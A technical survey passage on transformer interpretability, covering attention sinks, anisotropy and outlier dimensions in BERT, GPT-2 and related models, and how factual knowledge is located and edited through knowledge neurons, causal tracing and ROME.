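GPT-2's attention sink is at the first position, which received an average of 56.3% of attention in Ran-Milo and colleagues' test, close to the 57% that Vig and Belinkov had found on Wikipedia sentences. BERT's sinks are at special tokens and punctuation, and they move towards the end of the text in deeper layers. This difference is consistent with how the models mask attention, since every token in an encoder like BERT is visible to all the others and the first position therefore has no special advantage.

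Findings from diffusion language models, which also attend in both directions, support this. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found sinks in the middle and near the end of texts, some of which moved as the model filled in more words. According to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), masking the main sinks in these models reduces performance only slightly, while removing them from a decoder can severely damage it. The same may not be true of BERT, which makes its predictions in a single step.

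Full stops and line breaks can also become sinks in large decoders, so the contrast between encoders and decoders isn't absolute. Sun and colleagues found that these tokens attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, much like a first token, which can attend only to itself. In several Qwen models, Wong and colleagues found other sinks that appear only in the middle layers, on tokens with little meaning.

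Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, compared decoders with two encoders, BERT-base and XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. In both encoders, the main sink shifts from the start token in early layers to the end token in deeper ones, which agrees with Clark and colleagues' results for BERT. Ruscio and colleagues think that sinks act as fixed reference points for the other tokens' vectors, and attribute the shift to absolute position vectors. But GPT-2 has absolute position vectors too, and its sink stays at the start token. The encoders also differ from the decoders in masking and training objective, so this comparison can't identify the cause.

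Su and colleagues report that researchers have observed attention sinks in RoBERTa. A table by Ruscio and colleagues has a "RoBERTa" column, but this is apparently the multilingual model, the only RoBERTa variant they list. The plots published by DeBERTa's developers show one clear stripe, at the classification token.

Many systems use an encoder's final [CLS] vector to represent a whole sentence. *JTCSE* (2025) found that the deeper layers of BERT-like models attend disproportionately to [SEP] or the final punctuation rather than to [CLS], and argued that this makes the [CLS] vector a poorer summary.

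Measurements of sinks in ModernBERT and T5 are hard to find, but their designs rule out some possibilities. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) reports that only every third layer of ModernBERT-large lets all tokens attend to each other. In the other layers, a token can attend only to the 64 tokens on either side, so most tokens in a long text can't reach the special tokens at the two ends. Any sinks for those tokens would have to be on something closer, such as punctuation.

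T5 can't have GPT-2's circuit. As *Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED)* notes, T5's linear transformations have no biases, and T5 adds no position vectors to its input. The third term of the score disappears because there is no b_Q, and the first feed-forward layer has no p₁ to amplify.

T5's decoder could still develop a sink in another way. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* compared position encodings and found a sink measure of 35.5% with a relative encoding of T5's form and 32.7% with absolute position vectors. It also found a sink with no position encoding. The two percentages aren't closely comparable, because the model with the relative encoding had a much higher validation loss (5.45 against 3.74).

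T5's encoder has no causal mask to single out the first token, and its position biases depend only on the distance between tokens, so they can't make every position favour the same token. A sink in the encoder would probably have to depend on the token itself, and the end-of-sequence token is an obvious candidate.

For cross-attention, the closest evidence comes from a German-to-English translation model that Kobayashi and colleagues trained. Its decoder often gave large weights to the end-of-sentence token in the input, but that token's transformed vectors were short, as with BERT's separator. Accounting for vector length also made cross-attention more accurate for matching German words to English ones, reducing the error rate in the best layer from 29.8% to 25.0%.

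## The shape of the representation space

Extreme coordinates, like the ones behind GPT-2's attention sink, also distort comparisons between hidden states, which researchers usually make with cosine similarity. A layer is anisotropic if its vectors crowd into one part of the space, so that the hidden states of randomly chosen words have an average cosine similarity well above zero. In an isotropic layer, the vectors point in all directions and the average is about zero.

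Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions needed to describe a set of vectors. Each hidden state in BERT-base has 768 coordinates, but if the hidden states all lay on a flat sheet, their intrinsic dimension would be two.

One large coordinate can make a layer anisotropic by itself. Take four unrelated words with these invented vectors:

*bank* (10, 2, 0)
*green* (10, 0, 2)
*opera* (10, −2, 0)
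*seven* (10, 0, −2)

The cosine similarity of *bank* and *green* is 100 / 104, or 0.96, and the average over all six pairs is 0.95. These values are high because all four words have the same large first coordinate. Without it, the vectors for *bank* and *green* are at right angles, and those for *bank* and *opera* point in opposite directions.

### Anisotropy in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between random words in ELMo, BERT-base and the 12-layer GPT-2. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer. Similarity also tended to rise with depth in ELMo and BERT, although BERT's second-to-last layer was much more anisotropic than its last. Only ELMo's input layer, which uses neither context nor position, was isotropic.

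Ethayarajh subtracted the average similarity between random words from the other measurements, because a similarity of 0.95 between two occurrences of *bank* means little if random words average 0.99. After this adjustment, occurrences of the same word become less alike in deeper layers of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, and in GPT-2's last layer they are hardly more alike than random words. The representations of function words such as *the* and *of* vary the most between occurrences, although these words have few senses. Words from the same sentence become more alike in ELMo's upper layers and less alike in BERT's, while in GPT-2 they are no more alike than random words.

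Ethayarajh also estimated how well one fixed vector could replace all the occurrences of a word. With the occurrences stacked in a matrix that has singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the share that the best single direction captures is

σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

Ethayarajh (2019) measured how much of the variance in a word's vectors across contexts is explained by their first principal component. After subtracting the same measure for randomly sampled words, the average was below 5% in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Ethayarajh concludes that the models don't simply assign each word one of a few fixed sense vectors.

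This figure probably understates what a fixed vector can do. If the vectors for a word's occurrences have equal lengths and an average cosine similarity of c, the best direction must capture a share of at least c. Even random words average more than 0.2 in most of BERT's layers, so the unadjusted share should be above 20%. Yet Ethayarajh reports less than 5% for BERT even before the adjustment. The calculation may have subtracted each word's average vector first, as principal component analysis normally does. The figure would then measure how the occurrences scatter around their average, and the average could still be a good summary of the word.

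Benchmark results in the same paper suggest that fixed vectors capture a lot. Ethayarajh made one vector per word from BERT's first layer and compared the similarities between these vectors with human ratings of word similarity. The correlation was 0.315 on the SimLex-999 dataset, compared with 0.194 for GloVe, a standard set of context-free word vectors. Vectors from GPT-2's last layer reached 0.140.

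### The coordinates that dominate cosine similarity

A cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined which coordinates produce the anisotropy. They averaged each coordinate's contribution to the cosine similarity over 500,000 pairs of Wikipedia tokens, in the 12-layer versions of four models. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would supply 0.13% of the total.

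| Model | Average cosine, layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Share of the largest coordinate in layer 12 (%) | Share of the largest three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.484 | 0.485 | 0.640 | 0.885 | 76.3 | 97.2 |
| BERT | 0.066 | 0.382 | 0.506 | 0.370 | 68.6 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 0.143 | 0.679 | 0.696 | 0.745 | 66.3 | 94.5 |
| XLNet | 0.037 | 0.514 | 0.981 | 0.884 | 97.3 | 97.8 |

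When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five coordinates that contributed most to the average cosine similarity, it did not exceed 0.25 in any layer of any model. They call these coordinates "rogue dimensions", but the more common name is outlier dimensions.

The outlier dimensions have values that vary between tokens, so they can change which words look similar. A large coordinate with the same value for every word would raise all the similarities but mostly preserve their order. In BERT's layer 11, similarities computed without one coordinate explain only 4.6% of the variance in the original similarities. In GPT-2's last layer, they explain 82% after one coordinate is removed and 23% after three are removed.

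Much of this variation reflects position and punctuation. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, tokens at the start of different texts have an average similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. Full stops also have unusual values.

A simple correction is to standardize each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates have the same spread. Timkey and van Schijndel compared the models' similarity scores with human ratings from four datasets. Standardizing improved the match in every layer except BERT's early ones, and the last layers then matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones, or better. After they removed five coordinates, occurrences of the same word were clearly more alike than random words in every layer, including GPT-2's last. Ethayarajh's finding that GPT-2's last layer is almost entirely context-specific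 therefore depends heavily on a few coordinates. Linear probes are less affected by this problem because they can give an outlier coordinate a small weight.

### Switching outlier dimensions off

Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero in one of the last four layers and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity had almost no effect. The mismatch was smaller in BERT.

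In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) seem to have found the opposite. Each of BERT's layers ends with a normalization step that multiplies every coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. In BERT-base, the scale and bias are both unusually large at coordinates 308 and 381 in at least half of the layers. Setting them to zero in all 12 layers changes only 48 of the model's 110 million parameters. The table shows the loss on each model's own pretraining task.

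| Model | Coordinates switched off | Loss before | Loss after | After switching off random coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 5.49 | 2.29 |
| RoBERTa-base | 2 | 1.99 | 7.85 | 2.00 |
| ELECTRA, generator | 2 | 4.8 | 8.1 | not given |
| XLNet | 2 | 5.2 | 8.4 | not given |
| GPT-2, 770 million parameters | 1 | 3.0 | 3.2 | not given |

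For BERT-base, this is like going from a choice between 10 equally likely words to a choice between 93.

The two results are compatible because the researchers changed different numbers of layers. Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling the coordinates in only the last layer did little harm, and that the damage grew as they included earlier layers. A coordinate can therefore dominate cosine similarity in the last layer even if disabling it there hardly changes the output, while earlier layers still depend on it.

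GPT-2's small loss isn't comparable with the others. Its layers don't end with normalization, so Kovaleva and colleagues instead zeroed the weights that write each feed-forward layer's output to the coordinate. This left whatever the embeddings and attention heads write there in the residual stream. The model was also larger, and they switched off only one coordinate. With six switched off, perplexity rose more than 300-fold.

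BERT can learn to do without its outlier dimensions. Switching them off after fine-tuning on MNLI, the sentence-pair task, lowered accuracy by 27.9 points, but switching them off before fine-tuning lowered it by only 1.4.

*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) replicated the damage from removing outlier dimensions in BERT and RoBERTa and looked for its cause. It found that the size of a token's value in these dimensions correlates with how often the token occurs in the pretraining text, much more strongly than for random coordinates. For BERT's coordinate 381, the correlation is strongest in layers 4 to 6, where removing the coordinate also does the most harm. For coordinate 308, the correlation is strongest in the first layers, but removing the coordinate hurts masked-word prediction most near the end. RoBERTa also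 has one outlier dimension of each kind. Without its outlier dimensions, BERT predicts common words too often and rare words too seldom.

The vertical stripes in layer 10's attention patterns also disappeared in an example sentence pair. This suggests that BERT's outlier dimensions help produce its attention sinks, as the extreme coordinates do in GPT-2. The evidence is weaker than for GPT-2, because removing the outlier dimensions from every layer disrupts so much else that the stripes could disappear as a side effect.

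Token frequency can't fully explain outlier dimensions. Puccetti and colleagues also found them in an image model, whose input patches don't come from a fixed vocabulary of common and rare tokens. Switching off two outlier dimensions in that model lowered accuracy on a 100-class task from 92.5% to 84.9%. They found none in a protein model and a speech model, and think this may be because these models have only 30 to 40 different tokens.

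Training determines which coordinates become outliers. Kovaleva and colleagues found them at different positions, and with different signs, in two published copies of BERT-base. In a smaller BERT that they trained, the outlier emerged after about 50,000 steps, roughly when the loss began to fall.

### Encoders and decoders

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, compared three encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) with decoders including GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and Falcon. They measured anisotropy by taking the hidden states of all tokens in a layer, subtracting the average vector, and computing the share of the variance that lies along the direction where variance is greatest. Ethayarajh applied the same formula to one word at a time.

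This measure and the average cosine can give opposite results. In the four invented vectors, the first coordinate is always 10, so subtracting the average removes it. If it is 10 for *bank* and *opera* but −10 for *green* and *seven*, the average is zero and subtracting it changes nothing:

| First coordinate | Average cosine | Variance along the largest direction |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 0.95 | 50% |
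| 10 or −10 | −0.33 | 96% |

The average cosine responds to what the vectors share, while the variance measure responds to one direction in which they differ greatly.

The variance measure shows similar anisotropy in all layers of the encoders and a bell-shaped profile in the decoders, with a peak in the middle layers. In Timkey and van Schijndel's data for GPT-2, however, the middle layers are the least anisotropic by average cosine, which falls from 0.63 in layer 1 to 0.46 in layer 8 and then rises to 0.89 in layer 12. A claim about which GPT-2 layer is most anisotropic therefore has to specify the measure.

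*Linguistic Profiling of Transformer Embedding Geometry* (Domenichelli, Brunato and Dell'Orletta, 2026) compared BERT and GPT-2 on the same English sentences and found that BERT's hidden states were more isotropic and spread across more dimensions. The paper attributes GPT-2's stronger anisotropy to a compact cluster of tokens at the beginning of sentences, which fits the massive activations at GPT-2's first position. But these tokens can't explain GPT-2's high average cosine, which is still 0.62 among tokens elsewhere in the text.

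In both models, the representations of content words such as nouns and verbs, longer tokens, and predicates with several dependents take up more dimensions than those of short function words and modifiers that come before the word they modify. Averages over all tokens therefore also depend on the mix of words in the sample.

### Intrinsic dimension during training

Counting directions of variance works well for flat shapes but overstates the dimension of curved ones. A rolled-up sheet of paper takes up three directions, although two numbers are enough to locate a point on it. Razzhigaev and colleagues therefore estimated intrinsic dimension from distances between neighbours. For each vector, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. If μ is this ratio and d the intrinsic dimension, the share of vectors with a ratio above μ should be

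1 − F(μ) = μ⁻ᵈ

If the data has two dimensions, half of the vectors should be more than 1.41 times as far from their second-nearest neighbor as from their nearest. If it has ten, half should be more than 1.07 times as far. The two distances become more equal as the number of dimensions grows.

Razzhigaev and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of representations at training checkpoints of six decoders from the Bloom, Pythia and TinyLlama families. The average across layers rose sharply early in training and then declined, while the models' performance kept improving. They interpret this as the model first spreading information over many dimensions and then compressing it, but the measurements can't show what information the model gained or lost. They didn't track any encoders, so it is unclear whether BERT goes through the same two phases.

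### One direction in the middle layers

Li and Subramani counted how many principal components (the directions in which vectors vary most) are needed to explain a given share of the variance in word representations. The table gives the number needed for 90%.

| Model | Width | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 768 | 461 | 451 | 446 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 1,024 | 688 | 635 | 423 |
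| GPT-2, smallest | 768 | 402 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-2, largest | 1,600 | 838 | 1 | 914 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4,096 | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |

In the middle layer of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, a single direction explains 90% of the variance, but probes can still recover a word's inflection from these layers. Li and Subramani also list OLMo 2 among these compressed models, but their own numbers contradict this.

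Massive activations could explain why a single direction dominates, without any compression. Suppose one word in 20 comes first in its sentence and has a value of 100 in one coordinate, where all other words have 0, and the remaining coordinates together have a variance of 50. The large coordinate then has a variance of 475, about 90% of the total. The main direction separates first words from the rest, but the small coordinates still contain everything else about the words, and a probe can find it there.

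This would also fit the split between the models. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 normally process text without a special start token, so a massive activation falls on the first word. BERT, DeBERTa and Llama 3.1 put a special token first, and Li and Subramani did not include that token in their sample. Repeating the count without first words would test this explanation.

Other work finds that representations have many dimensions, even where counting principal components might suggest very few. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* found a phase of high intrinsic dimension in five language models, during which the representations first become useful for other tasks. These results need not conflict, because one extreme direction can account for most of a layer's variance and hardly affect the distances between neighbouring vectors.

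Li and Subramani also tried steering, which means adding a vector to a hidden state to change a property. To make the vector for an inflection such as the past tense, they took the average hidden state of past-tense words and subtracted a multiple of the average for the other inflections. They added this vector to the hidden states of 1,000 words and checked whether a trained classifier changed its answer. It nearly always did in most models, but in Qwen2.5 the rate dropped to 60–70% about a tenth of the way through the layers.

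In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Li and Subramani conclude that steering works less well in strongly compressed middle layers, although probes remain accurate there. The earlier version is less clear, because it reports less effective steering only for the Qwen2.5 models, although GPT-2 and Pythia have equally compressed middle layers. In one passage of that version, Li and Subramani also expect compression to make steering easier. The experiments measured only the classifier's answers, so they don't show whether steering would change what the models write.

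### Architecture, training or measure

Much of the reported anisotropy depends on the measure, because removing five of 768 coordinates eliminates most of it. The outlier dimensions are real, and BERT and RoBERTa depend on them. Training strongly affects their influence, since RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but twice the average cosine similarity in the last layer. In the decoders that Razzhigaev and colleagues followed, anisotropy by the variance measure also grew during training before levelling off.

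Some evidence suggests that the architecture contributes to anisotropy. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) reports anisotropy in character-based models, in image and speech models, and in untrained transformer layers. If rare tokens were the only cause, the character-based models should be much less anisotropic, because they have few or no rare tokens. The paper suggests that self-attention may be a cause, but notes that experiments on untrained layers don't account for training. *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) identifies a set of transformer models that are isotropic, so the architecture doesn't always produce strong anisotropy.

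Anisotropy may also matter less for performance than is often assumed. Razzhigaev and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ding and colleagues, which tested several methods for making representations more isotropic and found no significant improvement on practical tasks.

*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) found extremely high anisotropy in the decoders of T5 and ByT5, a version of T5 that reads bytes instead of word pieces. Rare word pieces therefore can't be the only cause in this family either, and position vectors can't be the source because T5 has none.

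The evidence on DeBERTa is limited to Li and Subramani's component counts for DeBERTa-v3-large. Explaining half of the variance takes 196 components in the first layer, 133 in the middle layer and 29 in the last. The counts for BERT-large are 138, 105 and 85, so the variance in the last layer is much more concentrated in DeBERTa-v3 than in BERT. The training objective may be the reason, as it may be for the steep loss of word identity in DeBERTa-v3's later layers. A count for ELECTRA, which has the same objective and BERT's architecture, would help test this.

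## Feed-forward layers and the retrieval of facts

Feed-forward layers contain most of GPT-2's weights outside the embeddings. The same is true of BERT-base, where each layer has about 2.4 million weights in its attention heads and 4.7 million in its feed-forward layer. A model that completes *The capital of Ireland is* with *Dublin* must store this fact somewhere in its weights, and researchers have mostly looked for such facts in the feed-forward layers.

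### Keys and values in a feed-forward layer

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the feed-forward layer, without its biases, as

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here x is a token's vector and f sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of K is a key, and the matching row of V is its value. These keys and values are separate from the ones in attention. Applying f to the dot product of x and a key gives that pair's coefficient. The layer multiplies each value by its coefficient and adds the results. BERT-base has 3,072 such pairs in each layer. Researchers call a pair a memory or a neuron, and its coefficient the neuron's activation.

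In an invented example, a model has read *The capital of Ireland is*, and x is (1, 2). The output matrix represents *Dublin* as (1, 0) and *Cork* as (0, 1), so *Dublin* has a score of 1 and *Cork* a score of 2. The layer has three memories:

| Key | Dot product with x | Coefficient | Value | Added to x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | 1 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
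| (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |

The new vector is (4, 2.5), and the probability of *Dublin* rises from 0.27 to 0.82. The third memory would strongly promote *Cork*, but its key doesn't match this input. With the first memory switched off, the probability of *Dublin* would be 0.18.

Geva and colleagues tested this account on a 16-layer model from outside the five families, trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys and collected the 25 sentence beginnings that gave each key its largest coefficients. For every key, graduate students found at least one pattern shared by three or more of the 25. The patterns were mostly shallow in the lower layers, such as texts ending in *substitutes*, and more often topics in the upper layers, such as television shows. Only one student examined each key, so we don't know how much two people would have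 agreed.

The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the output matrix, as the logit lens does with hidden states, and checked whether its top word matched the word that followed the example that most strongly activated the key. The words almost never matched in the first ten layers. The match rate then rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still low. A typical input activated 10 to 50% of a layer's memories, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from that of every memory. The model's predictions therefore usually combine many memories.

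Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, applied the same idea to GPT-2. A memory with coefficient m and value v adds m(v · e) to the score of a word with output vector e. They found that the words a value promotes often share a recognizable concept, and used this to cut GPT-2's toxic output by almost 50%. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared these memories with the features from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split hidden states into interpretable parts. The autoencoders' features were only slightly more interpretable than the memories.

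### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched BERT-base for the neurons that express particular facts. They used 27,738 facts from 34 relations, such as capital or place of birth, and put each fact in several wordings with a mask in place of the answer. They then gave every feed-forward neuron at the mask an attribution score:

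attribution = w̄ ∫₀¹ (∂P(αw̄) / ∂w) dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation, and P(αw̄) is the probability of the right answer when the activation is α times normal. This method, integrated gradients, raises the neuron's activation from zero in small steps and adds up how much the probability changes at each step. If only one neuron changes, as in the formula, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much the probability of the right answer falls when the neuron is off. For the first memory in the invented example, that is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64.

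For each wording of a fact, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons whose attribution score was at least a fifth of the maximum. They then kept only those shared by most wordings, to filter out neurons that respond to grammar or to a particular word. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the most active neurons instead of those with the highest attribution.

| | Knowledge neurons | Most active neurons |
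|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability, neurons off | −29.0% | −1.5% |
| Change in the answer's probability, activation doubled | +31.2% | −1.3% |
| Activation on web texts with subject and answer | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Activation on web texts with the subject only | 0.019 | 2.312 |
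| Activation on random texts | −0.018 | 2.244 |

Dai and colleagues adjusted the threshold for each relation until the average number of neurons per fact lay between two and five, so their average of about four does not show that BERT needs that many neurons for a fact. Switching the neurons off also lowers the answer's probability partly because the attribution score selects neurons whose loss would have that effect. The control neurons were not selected this way.

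The web texts are better evidence because they weren't used to choose the neurons. But Dai and colleagues masked the answer in texts that contained it and random words in the others, so the neurons might just respond to a missing place name. Some examples suggest that they respond to more than this. The neurons for Ireland's capital were most active on sentences that call Dublin the capital, and much less active on one that only recommends it to visitors. However, a neuron that responds to the word *capital* would behave the same way.

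Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the neurons' values and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, but never when they edited random neurons instead. To erase a whole relation, they set the values of 20 neurons to zero. Erasing places of birth this way raised perplexity by 107% for that relation and by 1% for others. These edits show that the neurons influence BERT's answers, although changing them usually didn't produce the intended answer.

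### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues approached the question by patching hidden states instead of scoring neurons. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, call their version causal tracing and applied it to the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. It takes three runs:

1. The model reads *The Space Needle is in downtown* and predicts *Seattle*. The researcher saves all its hidden states.
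2. The model reads the same text with random noise added to the embeddings of *The Space Needle*, and *Seattle* becomes much less likely.
3. The researcher repeats the noisy run but puts back one saved hidden state.

The rise in the probability of *Seattle* from the second run to the third is the indirect effect of that hidden state.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the hidden state of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Restoring only feed-forward outputs at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

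These figures come from restoring several neighbouring layers at once, so they don't identify a single feed-forward layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that the method does this because restoring one layer's output has little effect.

In another test, Meng and colleagues found stronger evidence that the middle feed-forward layers help retrieve facts. They restored an early hidden state at the last subject token but held the later feed-forward outputs there at their noisy values, and the early state lost its effect on the answer. Holding the attention outputs fixed did not have this result, so early information about the subject must pass through the feed-forward layers to influence the answer. They propose that these layers recall properties of the subject and that attention then copies the result to the end of the prompt.

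*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a similar pattern in GPT-J, a decoder with 6 billion parameters. Attention in its earliest layers also had a strong effect at the last subject token, perhaps because it joins the pieces of a name.

Tracing has two limits. First, its results depend on which words get the noise. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023) added noise to the words expressing the relation, such as *is in downtown*, in GPT-2 XL and found strong effects in early layers at those words. The importance of the last subject token is therefore partly a result of corrupting the subject. Second, *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) points out that Meng and colleagues relied on facts that GPT-2 XL gets right. A right answer can also be a good guess, for example that someone with an Italian name speaks Italian.

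To test their account on the weights, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME. It treats the feed-forward layer's second matrix, W, as a store that turns a key k into a value Wk, and changes it so that the subject's key k* gives a new value v*:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ
Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. A search finds the v* that makes the model give the new answer. If C is the identity matrix and k* is (1, 0), the edit changes the output for k* to v* and leaves the output for (0, 1) the same.

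They compared several methods on 7,500 false facts, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Each method has three scores. The first two are the percentage of cases in which the new answer is more likely than the true one, for the edited prompt and for rephrasings of it. The third is the percentage in which similar subjects keep their own right answers.

| Edit to GPT-2 XL | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompts | Similar subjects |
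|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Editing knowledge neurons barely changes GPT-2 XL's answers. But Dai and colleagues developed the method on BERT, so this result doesn't refute theirs.

### Why the two experiments point to different tokens

BERT's knowledge neurons were found at the mask, mostly in the top layers, while causal tracing in GPT-2 XL points to the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Much of this apparent difference between masked and causal models comes from how the studies were designed. Dai and colleagues scored only the neurons at the mask, where BERT outputs its answer, so they could not have found any at a subject token such as *Ireland*.

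The causal mask gives the last subject token a special role in GPT-2. It is the first position that can attend to the whole name, but it cannot attend to the words after it. The model can retrieve several properties of the subject there, such as the tower's city and its height, but has to select between them later. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) describes such a process, in which early layers add many attributes to the representation of the last subject token, and attention heads at the end of the prompt then use the relation to extract the right one.

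BERT attends in both directions, so it could combine subject and relation at either *Ireland* or the mask.

Recent work on masked diffusion models, which attend in both directions like BERT, suggests that the subject still matters without a causal mask. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* traced facts in LLaDA and Dream, two such models, and found the strongest effects in early to middle feed-forward layers at the last subject token. Causal models show the same pattern but with a stronger peak, so recall in the diffusion models seems to involve more positions or layers. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also traced recall in LLaDA to early feed-forward layers and replicated this in Dream. It replaced the subject with mask tokens instead of adding noise, because these models are trained on masked text. Running the same test on BERT at every position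 would show whether it also recalls facts at the subject.

### Responding to a fact, changing an answer and storing a fact

A statement such as "BERT stores this fact in four neurons" implies that the neurons respond to the fact, that changing them changes the answer, and that their weights hold the fact. The experiments support these claims to different degrees. The web texts are evidence that the neurons respond to the fact in BERT, and suppression and tracing show an influence on the answer in BERT and GPT-2 XL.

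Neither finding shows that the neuron stores the fact. A neuron that responds to any question about capitals and promotes the names of cities would be active for *The capital of Ireland is (mask)*, and switching it off would make *Dublin* less likely, but the link between Ireland and Dublin could be stored elsewhere. This is a realistic possibility because two facts with the same relation share more than one knowledge neuron on average. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for such neurons in decoders. It selected neurons using one set of facts, then switched them off on prompts with the same relation but different subjects and answers. Some of the neurons it found also interfered with other relations.

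Attention heads may also hold part of the link between a subject and a fact about it. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found heads in GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 that map a subject directly to the answer.

### Facts that can be edited almost anywhere

Treating successful edits as evidence of where a model stores a fact assumes that edits work best at that location. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact, edited it with ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers, and checked whether edits worked better at the layers where the trace was strong.

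Stronger traces at a layer did not predict more successful edits there. At layer 6, the default for editing GPT-J, stronger traces correlated with slightly less successful edits (r = −0.13), and at most layers there was almost no correlation. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, the traces peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that people usually edit, but editing within that range still worked.

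One weakness is that ROME averaged above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues got the same result with scores for rephrased prompts and similar subjects, with other editing methods, and in GPT-2 XL. On tasks more like tracing, such as erasing a fact or getting the right answer from a noisy subject, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance.

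This removes much of the support that ROME seemed to give the storage claim. ROME searches for a value that produces the new answer and writes it into the layer, without having to find or delete the old fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that such an edit can override information the model built up in other layers.

The result casts less doubt on the tracing itself. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact during a run, but they treat where to edit as a separate question. They also credit tracing with revealing the role of the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could hold a given fact. That would explain why edits succeed at many of those layers, but not why ROME also works in GPT-J's first layer and its 25th.

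### Edits that don't behave like new knowledge

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) questioned both methods in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They first applied Dai and colleagues' procedure to grammar, using sentences such as *Carl cures those horses*. In BERT, it found one neuron for the singular *this* and *that* and another for the plural *these* and *those*. Both neurons are in the top layers, like the neurons for facts, and the procedure located grammar about as precisely as facts. The neurons it finds are therefore not specific to factual knowledge.

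Niu and colleagues take the shared layers as evidence against the claim that BERT processes syntax in lower layers than meaning. But they scored neurons at the word to be predicted, and layers near the output probably affect that word more directly, whatever the subject matter. So earlier layers could still process grammar and facts differently.

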